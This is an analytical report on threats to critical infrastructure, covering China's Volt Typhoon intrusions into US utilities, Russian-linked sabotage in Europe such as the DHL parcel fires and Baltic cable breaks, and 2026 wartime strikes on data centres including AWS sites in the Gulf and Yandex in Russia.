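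The agencies inferred the purpose from the hackers' behaviour. Spies usually copy information and send it home, but Volt Typhoon mostly stole passwords, studied the networks' layout and then did very little. It came back to the same organisations for years to check that its access still worked. In one case it probably took files of account passwords from three servers over four years. Some victims were small organisations that served larger ones or important places, and they would have held few secrets of interest to a foreign government.

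The agencies concluded from this "with high confidence" that the hackers were positioning themselves to disrupt services, but said only that they were concerned China might use the access in a crisis or war. Canada's agency thought the direct threat to Canada was probably lower, but expected an attack on American infrastructure to affect Canada too.

The advisory gives detailed technical evidence of the break-ins but much less public evidence connecting them to Beijing. The allied agencies' support makes the attribution somewhat more credible, though less than five independent investigations would, because the five countries share intelligence.

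### Why the intruders are hard to notice

Security software often works by recognising malicious programs, but Volt Typhoon rarely installs any once it is inside a network. It logs in with stolen passwords and uses administrative tools already on the victim's computers, a practice called living off the land. It has also deleted records of its activity, and in some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours.

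The hackers thus look like employees. They get much of an insider's access without recruiting an insider, so screening employees of any nationality would not keep them out.

Their connections do not obviously come from China either, because they pass through hijacked routers in American homes and small offices. Since nothing breaks, customers do not complain, and a small utility may have nobody with the time or training to look for intruders.

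### Ten months in Littleton

Littleton, Massachusetts, is a town of about 10,000 people with its own electricity and water utility. Volt Typhoon had access to the utility's operational network from February to November 2023, according to TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*. The utility learned of the break-in from the FBI.

The security company Dragos worked on the case and published an account in March 2025. Dragos said the hackers had sought operating procedures and data about the layout of the grid, and had not obtained sensitive customer records. This resembles the group's thefts elsewhere, in which it takes maps, network diagrams and operating instructions, according to Dragos, as reported by The Record. Littleton's customers lost no service, and the utility rearranged its network to make the stolen information less useful.

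A criminal would probably have preferred the customer records. Operating procedures are more useful for interfering with a grid, although an intelligence service might also use them to learn how American utilities work.

It is unclear why the hackers chose Littleton, which is far from the Pacific and too small to matter much to the national grid. They may have wanted practice, or found the utility easy to enter. One small utility would be a minor loss in a war, but the same methods could work against many at once.

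### From Microsoft's report to the Geneva meeting

In May 2023 Microsoft disclosed the group's activity, which it traced back to mid-2021, and named the group Volt Typhoon. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft had only medium confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Nine months after Microsoft's disclosure, the government advisory raised the confidence to high, extended the warning to energy, water and transport, and dated the earliest access to 2019 or before. *Chinese hackers are positioning to strike U.S. critical infrastructure* (Meyer, 2024) adds that Dragos had just found the group in the emergency-services network of a large American city.

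In December 2023, the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of American routers in the KV botnet, a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon used to hide the origin of its connections. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, published in January 2024, explains that most of the routers were too old to receive security updates and that restarting a router would undo the FBI's protection. Cleaning the routers did not remove the hackers from any utility they had already entered.

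China denies any involvement. In 2024 a Chinese government cybersecurity centre claimed Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang, and said American agencies had invented the link to Beijing to win funding from Congress. In another hacking case, a Chinese spokesman accused the United States of "unfounded smear attacks", Courthouse News reported. The agencies do benefit from alarming Congress, but ransomware gangs make money by locking up data and demanding payment. Volt Typhoon stayed quiet for years and is not known to have demanded a ransom.

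Chinese officials may have been less categorical in private. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that when Biden administration officials raised Volt Typhoon at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, a Chinese foreign ministry official made remarks that connected the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans understood this as an indirect admission and a warning. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources who described the remarks as ambiguous, so the report is weak evidence of Chinese responsibility, though somewhat better evidence of how American officials came to see the purpose of the intrusions.

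### The August 2026 seizures

On 26 August 2026 the American authorities announced another operation against Chinese hackers who had targeted critical infrastructure, this time a group other than Volt Typhoon. The Justice Department (2026) said it had seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. It attributed the platforms to QTFY, a group that worked for a private company in Nanjing.

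Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, separates the three Chinese botnets that the United States had disrupted by then:

| Network | Group linked to it | Disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| KV botnet | Volt Typhoon | December 2023 |
| Raptor Train | Flax Typhoon | September 2024 |
| QTRouter, used with QScan | QTFY | August 2026 |

Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network* likewise describes Volt Typhoon's botnet as separate. QTFY also seems to have had a different purpose. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* calls its work espionage and dates it to 2018. In September 2024 QTFY broke into three of the Energy Department's national laboratories. It tried and failed to enter the US Senate's network in March 2026, though the Justice Department lists the Senate among the victims.

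The two groups could still have shared a customer. QTFY sold its services to China's Ministry of State Security and the army, according to The Korea Times' *US disrupts platforms allegedly used by Chinese hackers* (2026), and its targets included power companies. But nothing in the public case shows that Volt Typhoon lost any access because of the August seizures.

### Whether the access persists

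In July 2025 Kristina Walter, a senior NSA official, said that the Volt Typhoon hackers had "really failed". She argued that they had wanted to stay hidden in American networks for a long time, but that the government and private companies had found them and taught others how to look for them.

In February 2026, however, Dragos reported that a group it considers closely related to Volt Typhoon had continued to break into American electricity, oil and gas companies during 2025. The Record quoted a Dragos assessment that part of the country's infrastructure "is currently compromised and will remain compromised" if nothing changes. In Dragos's view, some utilities will never have the means to find an intruder.

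In October, Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026) described the network that Volt Typhoon had used since late 2023. Black Lotus Labs is the research arm of Lumen, a telecommunications company that carries a large amount of internet traffic. It found that the hackers had begun building a replacement for the KV botnet before the FBI disrupted it. They now assemble a new chain of hijacked devices for each operation and clean up afterwards. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026), lead researcher Michael Horka said that a new chain takes less than two minutes to build, so there is no fixed network to take down.

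Over three years the researchers notified hundreds of victims, including telecoms companies, defence contractors, government bodies, and water and energy organisations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites unnamed sources who say Energy Department facilities were also affected.

It is unclear from the number of notifications how many networks the hackers still occupy, because some victims will have removed them. Horka also warned that the findings were not a full count. Dragos and Lumen both sell security services and gain from alarming reports, but Lumen's earlier work on the KV botnet was sound enough for the FBI to act on it. Researchers at Cisco, a maker of network equipment, have also described a hacking group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with the new network, according to Help Net Security's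 *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026).

Walter may have been right about the intrusions her agency had found. As a judgement on the whole campaign, her claim now looks wrong.

### Delay, coercion or deterrence

American officials think the access could help China in a war over Taiwan. The possible uses they mention include gathering intelligence, causing public panic, and slowing the American military's response, according to *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026).

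The locations of the targets support the idea that the hackers want to delay US forces. They have broken into networks in Guam, and Black Lotus Labs found that their most frequent targets were in Hawaii, California and Texas. These states have large bases, and companies there supply communications and transport to forces in the Pacific. Military bases often buy electricity, water and telephone service from civilian companies, so an attacker might slow a deployment without hacking a military network. But California and Texas also have many other organisations worth hacking, so the targets in Hawaii and Guam are stronger evidence.

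Coercion would work through civilians, since voters might press the government to stay out of the war if enough towns lost water or power. This aim would explain the Littleton intrusion better than a plan to delay the navy does. But the sabotage could also backfire by making Americans angrier at the attacker, as German sabotage did before 1917.

Deterrence would work before a war, by persuading American leaders that defending Taiwan would bring disruption at home. A threat can deter only people who know about it, and the hackers worked hard to stay hidden, so China may not have planned the access as a threat. But it could serve as one once it became public in 2023. If the account of the Geneva meeting is accurate, Chinese officials were willing to let it serve that purpose.

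Some of the access may be for ordinary espionage. *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) refers to systems with "zero espionage value", which is plausible for a town's waterworks but much less so for the defence contractors, government networks and universities with military ties on Black Lotus Labs' list, whose information any intelligence service would want. The agencies' 2024 argument from the choice of targets therefore applies better to the utilities than to everything Volt Typhoon has done since.

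These purposes can coexist, and the hackers may not know which one their leaders would choose. The difference matters more to the defenders, who should start with the companies that serve bases and ports if the aim is delay. If the aim is coercion, almost any town could be a target.

Vish wants the United States to declare that it will not tolerate foreign military hackers in civilian utilities, whatever their intentions, and to respond with measures such as tighter limits on Chinese imports. This would avoid the problem of proving intent. But officials would still have to decide which systems have no intelligence value, and the rule could also bind the United States. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that American hackers had placed code inside Russia's electricity grid.

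### From office networks to physical damage

Most of the access described in the 2024 advisory was to information technology, the office computers that handle email, accounts and passwords. Separate control systems, known as operational technology, run the pumps, switches and turbines. To cause physical damage, an attacker has to move from the office computers to the control systems, understand the particular equipment, and get past its safety devices and operators.

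According to the advisory, Volt Typhoon reached a control system in one confirmed case and was in a position to move to a second one. The agencies also warned that the group's access could let it interfere with energy and water controls or with server-room cooling, though the advisory does not discuss AI sites.

Dragos now sees Volt Typhoon as more dangerous than it did in early 2024. At that time it had not seen the group show that it could disrupt or destroy industrial equipment, according to Dark Reading's *Volt Typhoon Hits Multiple Electric Utilities, Expands Cyber Activity*. The group had entered a large city's emergency services but had not reached the operational network there. Two years later, Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, said the hackers were "getting inside the control loop" at utilities, and that what they learned there was useful only for disruption or destruction, as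 SoylentNews reports. Lee did not report that they had broken anything, and outsiders cannot check how close they came to doing so.

Attackers can sometimes cause disruption without reaching control systems. In May 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and it stayed closed for about five days. An attacker who reached only the offices of many utilities might also cause days of trouble. Lasting damage to heavy machinery would be much harder to cause. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid did reach the controls, and the outages lasted hours.

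After a government warns of hidden intruders, ordinary failures also start to look like attacks. In November 2026, a week of outages hit American airlines, banks, Microsoft services and an internal NSA network. Senior officials told Congress they had found no evidence of a cyberattack, according to ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026). The NSA outage followed the repair of newly discovered software flaws, and Wall Street executives and the NSA said rushed fixes had overwhelmed some systems.

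## Russian-linked sabotage in Europe since 2022

Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe is cruder than Volt Typhoon's quiet intrusions. People hired for a single job set fires or plant explosives, and police often catch them. Russia openly bombards infrastructure inside Ukraine, including data centres, but it uses attacks it can deny against the countries that arm Ukraine, and it rejects the accusations.

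The sabotage campaign escalated in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. According to *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe’s Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, Russia wants to destabilise European governments and make support for Ukraine so burdensome that it loses public backing.

### Hired for one job

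European governments expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats and intelligence officials between February 2022 and October 2024, according to *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. This left Russia with fewer officers in Europe, so it relied more on people it could recruit remotely.

Recruiters look for people on the messaging app Telegram and in online game chats. According to The Cipher Brief's *Russia’s is Waging a Sabotage Shadow War on Europe*, a recruit may start by photographing buildings or posting cards, and later be asked to burn a vehicle or plant a bomb. Recruiters offer alternatives to people who find the first request too serious, according to Libertad Digital's *Reclutados por internet para sembrar el caos* (2026), which summarises a November 2026 IISS paper.

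Recruiters usually pay in cryptocurrency, and the sums can be small for the risk. In one case in western Ukraine, recruiters promised two teenagers $1,700 each to place a device. It was detonated remotely, killing one and maiming the other.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and the think tank GLOBSEC have studied who takes these jobs. Their 2025 report identified 131 people, at least 35 of whom had criminal backgrounds, according to Odessa Journal. The typical recruit was a Russian-speaking man in his thirties from a former Soviet country who was short of money. By February 2026 the researchers had identified 172 people, and about 95% of the perpetrators had no formal ties to Russian intelligence.

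Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said that criminals working for cash were "not reliable". His counterpart at MI5, Ken McCallum, said they are easier to stop because they have no diplomatic immunity.

A recruit who knows only a Telegram nickname cannot tell the police who gave the order. Several layers of intermediaries may separate him from a Russian officer, so an arrest rarely leads to the person who paid. Not knowing his employer can also make the recruit harder to convict of working for a foreign state, because he can plausibly say he didn't know he was doing so.

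### The DHL parcels

On 19 July 2024 a man in Vilnius, Lithuania, sent four parcels to Britain and Poland through the couriers DHL and DPD. They contained incendiary devices hidden in massage pillows. ČT24's *Výbuchy ve skladech DHL organizovali Rusové napojení na rozvědku, tvrdí Litva* gives the Lithuanian prosecutors' account. One parcel caught fire at Leipzig airport in Germany on 20 July, another in a lorry in Poland the next day and a third in a DHL warehouse in Birmingham on 22 July. The fourth device failed, and investigators recovered it intact.

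The fires did about €126,000 of damage in Germany, nearly €400,000 in Britain and €62,000 in Poland, according to Press.lv's *Роковые 13 минут*. Germany's domestic intelligence chief said the Leipzig parcel could have brought down a plane if it had ignited in flight. A DHL security manager told the court in Vilnius that the plane due to carry it should have left at 5:30 but was late, and the device ignited at 5:43. Investigators also found test parcels sent to the United States and Canada, which a Polish prosecutor said were the intended destinations for later devices.

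None of this required an insider, because the sender was a customer and the airport's X-ray screening missed the device. But DHL could locate each of the roughly 140 parcels in the burnt container, which helped investigators trace the fire to Vilnius.

Lithuanian prosecutors say Russian military intelligence, the GRU, organised the attacks. A joint team of investigators from five countries had identified 22 people acting for Russian intelligence by the time Lithuania sent its case to court in March 2026, according to Jauns.lv's *Lietuvā tiesās piecas personas par sprādzienbīstamiem sūtījumiem uz Lielbritāniju un Poliju*. The five men accused in Lithuania face up to ten years in prison.

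Another five people are on trial in Warsaw. All ten defendants deny the terrorism charges and say they did not knowingly work for Russian intelligence, according to UA.News' *Lithuania and Poland try 10 suspects in GRU sabotage cases*. One defendant is a 63-year-old Ukrainian who has lived in Latvia for more than 30 years. One of the suspected organisers, a former Russian submarine commander, is godfather to the defendant's son, so recruitment did not depend only on strangers meeting online.

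Money may not have been the only motive. According to The Insider's Russian edition, a Ukrainian defendant in Warsaw had told investigators that an unknown handler who had information about his relatives in Ukraine forced him to arm the devices. In court he said only that he had passed four boxes to a stranger, and he denied acting for Russia. The evidence of an organised network is strong, but the courts still have to decide what each defendant knew.

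### The Warsaw–Lublin railway

On 15 November 2025 an explosion damaged the railway between Warsaw and Lublin, which carries military aid towards Ukraine. It also damaged the floor of a wagon on a passing freight train, but killed nobody. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the attackers had "most likely intended to blow up the train", according to *Russia Escalates Attacks on Europe*, a *Wall Street Journal* editorial reprinted by Hindustan Times. Crews reopened the line within days.

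Polish prosecutors charged three Ukrainians with carrying out the attack for Russia. Two had fled to Belarus, a close Russian ally, and Poland asked for their extradition. Police arrested the third five days after the explosion. Prosecutors accuse this suspect of driving one of the others to inspect the site in September. No verdict has been publicly reported.

Poland responded to the track damage by sending thousands of soldiers to guard infrastructure across the country and closing Russia's last consulate there. This response cost far more than the damaged track. Kinga Redlowska, a security expert quoted in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), says that even failed attacks help Russia by creating fear and draining security resources.

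Hiring Ukrainians may have a similar benefit for Russia, because it can turn Poles against Ukrainian refugees. Roughly a million of these refugees live in Poland. Notes from Poland's *Poland is primary focus of Russian sabotage finds international report* (2026) reports 31 Russian-linked sabotage cases in the country in four years. Even if Ukrainians had carried out all of them, nationality would be a very poor guide to who was dangerous. An Estonian security official says Russian services recruit people regardless of citizenship and are particularly interested in those who need to travel to Russia.

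### The Eagle S

On 25 December 2024 the Eagle S, a Cook Islands-flagged tanker carrying Russian oil, dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres across the bed of the Gulf of Finland. It broke Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, and four data cables. Finnish officers boarded the ship from helicopters and seized it.

Estlink 2 was out of service for about six months. Its owners are claiming €55.3 million for repairs and another €50 million for lost income, according to The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*. Households kept their electricity because a second cable and local power stations replaced the lost supply. Data cables are faster to repair. When one between Finland and Germany broke in November 2024, its operator restored it in ten days.

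In August 2025, Finland charged the captain and two officers of the tanker Eagle S over damage to Baltic Sea cables. Prosecutors asked for at least two and a half years in prison, while the men blamed a technical fault. The Helsinki District Court dismissed the case on 3 October because it could not apply Finnish criminal law, according to The Star's *Finnish court dismisses case against crew in Baltic Sea cable breach trial* (2025). The cables had broken in international waters, where the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea allows only the ship's flag state or the accused's own country to prosecute a crew over a navigation accident. Only the Cook Islands, Georgia and India could therefore prosecute. Finland had to pay about €195,000 in defence costs, according to Militarnyi's *Finland Refused to Try Captain of Eagle S Tanker for Damaging Cables*.

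Henrik Ringbom, a Finnish professor of maritime law, called the result "completely unreasonable". He warned that ships could go on breaking cables with impunity as long as their flag states did not care.

On 27 August 2026 the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the dismissal. It accepted that the anchor might have dropped by accident. But when the Finnish authorities contacted the ship on the afternoon of the incident, the crew falsely told them that both anchors were up and secured. The ship then dragged its anchor for more than three hours and broke four more cables. The court held that this was no longer an accident, and that Finland could prosecute because the damage had affected its own power and telecommunications.

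The case went back to the district court, though the parties had until 26 October to seek leave to appeal to the Supreme Court. The three men have left Finland, so it may be difficult to hold a trial. Even a conviction would not establish that Russia gave an order, because the charges concern only the officers' actions.

### Accident or sabotage

Officials from several countries around the North and Baltic Seas told The Record that their governments were increasingly confident that the recent cable breaks were accidents, not directed by the Kremlin. Many of the ships involved have links to Russia's "shadow fleet", up to 1,000 ageing, obscurely owned vessels that carry oil and other goods under sanctions. Such ships might well have faulty anchors and careless crews. Swedish prosecutors concluded in 2025 that the Vezhen had broken a cable between Sweden and Latvia because of bad weather, poor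 equipment and poor seamanship.

The Northern Voices' *The Anchor Problem* reports that Nordic governments and investigators publicly rejected the claim that the cable cuts were accidents. It notes that the same type of vessel has cut many cables in the same sea during the same war, though no court has convicted anyone.

The pattern is a reason for suspicion, but weaker evidence than it looks. Sanctions pushed Russian oil onto old ships, many of which pass through the Baltic, so accidents there would probably have become more common anyway. The Eagle S crew's false answer is not proof of sabotage either, because a negligent crew would also have had something to hide. Officials could still be wrong, as they were when they first called Black Tom an accident. But the public evidence that Russia ordered the cable breaks is much weaker than the evidence that it was behind the DHL parcels.

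Another trial may test the same points of law. In June 2026 Finland charged the captain and bosun of the Fitburg, a cargo ship that had dragged a damaged anchor for at least 130 kilometres on New Year's Eve and damaged seabed infrastructure. They deny wrongdoing and plan to argue that Finland has no jurisdiction.

### Why the counts differ

The disputed cables are one reason why nobody agrees on how many attacks Russia has carried out. CSIS describes both the Eagle S and the Vezhen as part of the Russian campaign, whereas a researcher who accepted the Swedish finding would leave the Vezhen out. The main counts also define an incident differently:

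| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Attacks and plots with actual or intended physical effects, each with at least three credible sources | 3 in 2022, 12 in 2023, 34 in 2024 |
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | Operations and plots that evidence ties confidently to Russia | 151 from February 2022 to February 2026 |
| IISS | Russian-linked incidents, including reconnaissance | About 100 in the year to September 2025, about 90 in the next year |
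| German security agencies | Suspected sabotage in Germany, including repeated drone sightings | 320 in 2025 |

The IISS totals are approximate, calculated from the numbers and percentages for arson and explosives in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*.

CSIS leaves out most hacking, so its count would probably omit the December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites, which did not interrupt power or heat. The German total is best read as a count of suspected incidents. The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026) notes that conclusively identifying who was behind the incidents is difficult.

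CSIS found that sabotage attacks nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and IISS found that they almost quadrupled, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says* (2026). Their counts for early 2025 differ much more. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Sabotage as a New Normal* reports that Seth Jones of CSIS counted only four cases in the first half of the year. The latest IISS paper lists 55 incidents between November 2024 and March 2025, though it includes reconnaissance and draws on another year of investigations.

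The most recent months tend to look quieter in these counts than they were, because many incidents are added late. In February 2026, *Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (Lanchès and Rekawek, 2026) added 41 incidents to the ICCT and GLOBSEC list, but only 12 of them had happened since the previous report.

IISS found that sabotage rose by 16% in the year to September 2026. Arson attacks increased from seven to 14 and incidents involving explosives from four to 11. The total number of incidents still fell because reconnaissance incidents dropped by 49%, according to UA.News' *Attacks on Starlink and the Involvement of Criminal Elements*. Russia's agents seem to have been watching less and attacking more, although agents who only take photographs are the easiest to miss.

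### The campaign in late 2026

IISS says unskilled recruits still carry out most operations, but it describes a growing group of semi-skilled agents who can use explosives. Russian intelligence officers handle the most important targets themselves.

On 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives that had failed to detonate was found near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport, according to UNN's *Russian sabotage incidents in Europe increased by 16% over the year*. Germany concluded that Russia was responsible and ordered it to close its consulate in Bonn.

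Communications sites became targets that autumn. On 23 September, two masked people allegedly set fire to a ground station in Poland belonging to Starlink, the satellite internet network that Ukraine's army relies on. Similar attacks followed in Bulgaria and Lithuania in October, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals*. German police arrested two Turkish citizens over the Polish fire, and the four countries planned a joint investigation.

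IISS concludes that the campaign has so far failed in its main purpose. European governments have continued to send Ukraine military aid, and their own defence spending rose by 12.6% in 2025. The institute recorded no casualties in the operations it reviewed, according to Fakti.bg, citing the *WSJ*. French police suspect sabotage in a September derailment in Normandy that injured 44 people, but that does not establish that Russia was responsible.

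The institute nevertheless thinks that an attack with many casualties is becoming more likely and that arrests and expulsions have not deterred Russia. It wants NATO countries to announce in advance how they would respond to different levels of harm. The *Wall Street Journal* editorial objects that Russia might take this as permission for anything below the announced threshold, and that NATO would lose credibility if it failed to act when Russia crossed it. The editorial instead favors punishing Russia now for past attacks by confiscating some of the $230 billion in Russian assets frozen in Europe.

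## Attacks on data centres in 2026 and the exposure of US sites

Most of the attacks on data centres in 2026 were open military strikes, not sabotage. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all gave public reasons for their attacks. The strikes are useful evidence about sabotage because a burnt server hall takes the same time to replace whether a drone or an arsonist started the fire.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

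Before dawn on 1 March 2026, in the first days of a war with the United States and Israel, Iran used drones to attack two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A drone also damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain. According to an analysis published by Georgia Tech, these were the first deliberate wartime attacks on commercial data centres, though it is less clear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site.

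AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from fire suppression caused further damage, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the outages interrupted some banking.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are clusters of one or more data centres. A customer who keeps copies in two zones should be able to keep operating if either fails. The March strike in Bahrain damaged one zone, and AWS began advising customers to move to other regions. In April a second zone failed and the whole region went offline. AWS said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

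Most customers had left Bahrain by then. They were lucky that about a month passed between the two failures. If both zones had failed on the first night, customers without a copy in another region would have had no chance to make one.

On 15 September AWS gave up trying to recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. It said it had tried every way of restoring the data that customers had not moved from Bahrain. Work on the other two zones in the Emirates was continuing, more than six months after the strikes. AWS promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027, which suggests that the Bahrain region will be out of service for at least nine months.

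Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again on 21 July. It claimed that the company provided cloud services to American military intelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*. UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the United States and Israel also hit data centres in Tehran linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

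### Data centres in Kyiv

Russia destroyed a Ukrainian government backup data centre in February 2022, but it did not attack commercial ones systematically until September 2026. RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»*, a Russian-language chronology, begins with a strike on the operator BeMobile. Cloud companies that rented space there had brief failures and moved most of their services to backup sites.

Later strikes caused more disruption. On 23 September Russia hit several sites in Kyiv, and about 100,000 households had trouble with their internet connections. Over the next two days it struck what RTVI describes as the country's largest data centre, and several television channels went off the air. One operator, Cosmonova, was hit twice in a day and closed its data centre for good. Aaj Tak, an Indian news channel, counts 14 operators attacked in 12 days.

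Russia's defence ministry said the sites supplied communications and computing to the Ukrainian army. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, thought the strikes had a broader economic aim and that the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after battlefield setbacks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*.

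The hosting company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data centre on 23 September, but only about one in 20 of its customers noticed any effect. Chris Stokel-Walker reports in *Scientific American* that MiroHost had already reserved servers in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. MiroHost's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, said the company had in effect doubled its computing capacity to prepare for an attack. Its staff were in a shelter elsewhere when the building was hit, so the people who knew how to run the replacement servers survived.

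### Yandex and Sberbank

Ukraine retaliated in October against Yandex, the technology company that provides much of Russia's search, payments, taxis and cloud computing. Drones hit its data centre in Sasovo on 8 October, another in Kaluga the next day and a third in the Vladimir region on 11 October. The Sasovo and Vladimir centres shut down completely. Yandex said the Kaluga strike knocked out several modules.

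Russians could not order taxis, pay for things or read their email. The failures also affected an airport, a service that diabetics use to monitor their glucose, and companies that only rented servers from Yandex, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Customers in at least six other countries had similar problems.

Yandex regularly practised switching off one of its six data centres and moving the work to the other five, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. But two complete closures and a partial one used up its spare capacity, and it advised cloud customers to rent servers from its competitors.

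It is unclear how much equipment Yandex lost. On 29 October the company said that everyone could use its services again, although engineers were still restoring some functions, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» отозвал прежние прогнозы по выручке и EBITDA после атак на дата-центры*. It also withdrew its financial forecast for the year, as The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026) reports. Earlier in the month Oleg Shakirov, a researcher on cyber policy, had said that nobody really knew the scale of the damage, but that it was probably significant because two sites were still offline. Both accounts could be right, because a company can restore an app by running it on fewer servers even if half its machines are ruined.

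The losses may have been worst for AI. Yandex trains its models on three supercomputers, all in data centres that Ukraine struck. Two were at Sasovo, where a fire broke out, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. Nobody outside the company knows whether they survived. The machines use Nvidia's A100, an American-designed chip from 2020 that sanctions stop Russia from buying openly. Russia will probably struggle to replace the chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. It could probably get some from smugglers, who have supplied it with other banned chips, but fewer and at a higher price.

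These machines are tiny by the standards of the leading AI companies. When Yandex announced them in 2021, they had about 3,800 A100s in total, or roughly 1,200 H100e. Colossus 2 has more than a thousand times as much computing power. Destroying the Yandex machines would barely change the world's compute stock, but it could set back one of the few Russian companies that train large models.

On 14 October Ukrainian drones hit a data centre in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Sberbank said its services were working normally, but this is weak evidence of how much damage was done, because the site was still under construction. Aaj Tak reports that it was due to house Russia's largest supercomputer from 2027, so any computing capacity lost would be future capacity.

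Zelensky claimed that the Yandex strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media. Some cybersecurity experts measured a drop of about half in Russian bot traffic, but independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted disinformation campaigns, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, which summarises a Politico article.

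### Why some operators recovered quickly

The operators that recovered quickly had spare capacity somewhere the attacker did not hit:

| Operator | What it lost | What it had left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroHost, Kyiv | Its data centre | Reserved servers in three other countries | About one customer in 20 affected |
| Datagroup, Kyiv | A data centre, beyond repair | Backup sites | Services continued |
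| AWS, Bahrain | The whole region | AWS regions in other countries | Most customers moved, but data left behind was lost |
| Yandex | Two of six sites shut, a third damaged | Three other sites, with too little spare capacity | Access restored within three weeks, some functions later |

A backup site can also be within the attacker's reach. Yandex's data centres were in different regions of Russia, far enough apart that a fire or power cut would affect only one, but Ukrainian drones could reach several. The zones in Bahrain had the same weakness on a smaller scale. Russia could have hit MiroHost's servers in Poland only by attacking a NATO country.

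Many customers had not even copied their data, although this was much cheaper than duplicating computers. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, told Stokel-Walker that cloud companies already offer ways to spread work between regions, but that many customers ignore them because they are expensive and complex.

An AI company with backup copies of its model weights would still need somewhere to run them. MiroHost could double its capacity because ordinary web servers are cheap and easy to rent. A duplicate of a 1,000-megawatt AI site would cost nearly $12 billion, excluding chips, and would sit idle until it was needed.

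No AI company is likely to pay for that. After losing a site, a developer would probably stop some of its training and use the remaining chips to answer customers' requests. Users might notice little, while the development of new models slowed. A company like Anthropic, which had about two-fifths of its compute on one campus at the end of 2025, might have to cut both training and customer service capacity.

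### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of war does not protect data centres as a category. Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions allows an attack on an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Russia and Ukraine have ratified the protocol. The United States and Iran have not, but most lawyers consider this rule binding on every country.

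Kubo Mačák, an expert in international humanitarian law quoted by UA.News, said a data centre might qualify as a military target if it stored military intelligence or ran military AI tools. Hosting propaganda accounts would not be enough, so Zelensky's remark about bots would not justify the Yandex strikes even if it were true.

Ukraine presented the strikes as retaliation for Russia's. A senior official said Kyiv wanted to show that two could play this game, according to an Armenian translation of the Politico article. Article 52 also prohibits reprisals against civilian objects, so retaliation is not a legal defence. Ukraine would need to show that the Russian military used these particular sites. Politico reports that the strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications, which would be a stronger argument than retaliation if Ukraine could support it. Joseph Jarnecki,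 a fellow at the British think tank RUSI, thinks the strikes probably broke the law.

Even if the Russian army did use Yandex's servers, Ukraine had to weigh the expected military advantage against the harm to civilians. That harm is hard to predict because an attacker can look up which company owns a building but will rarely know what depends on the servers inside, such as a diabetic's glucose monitor.

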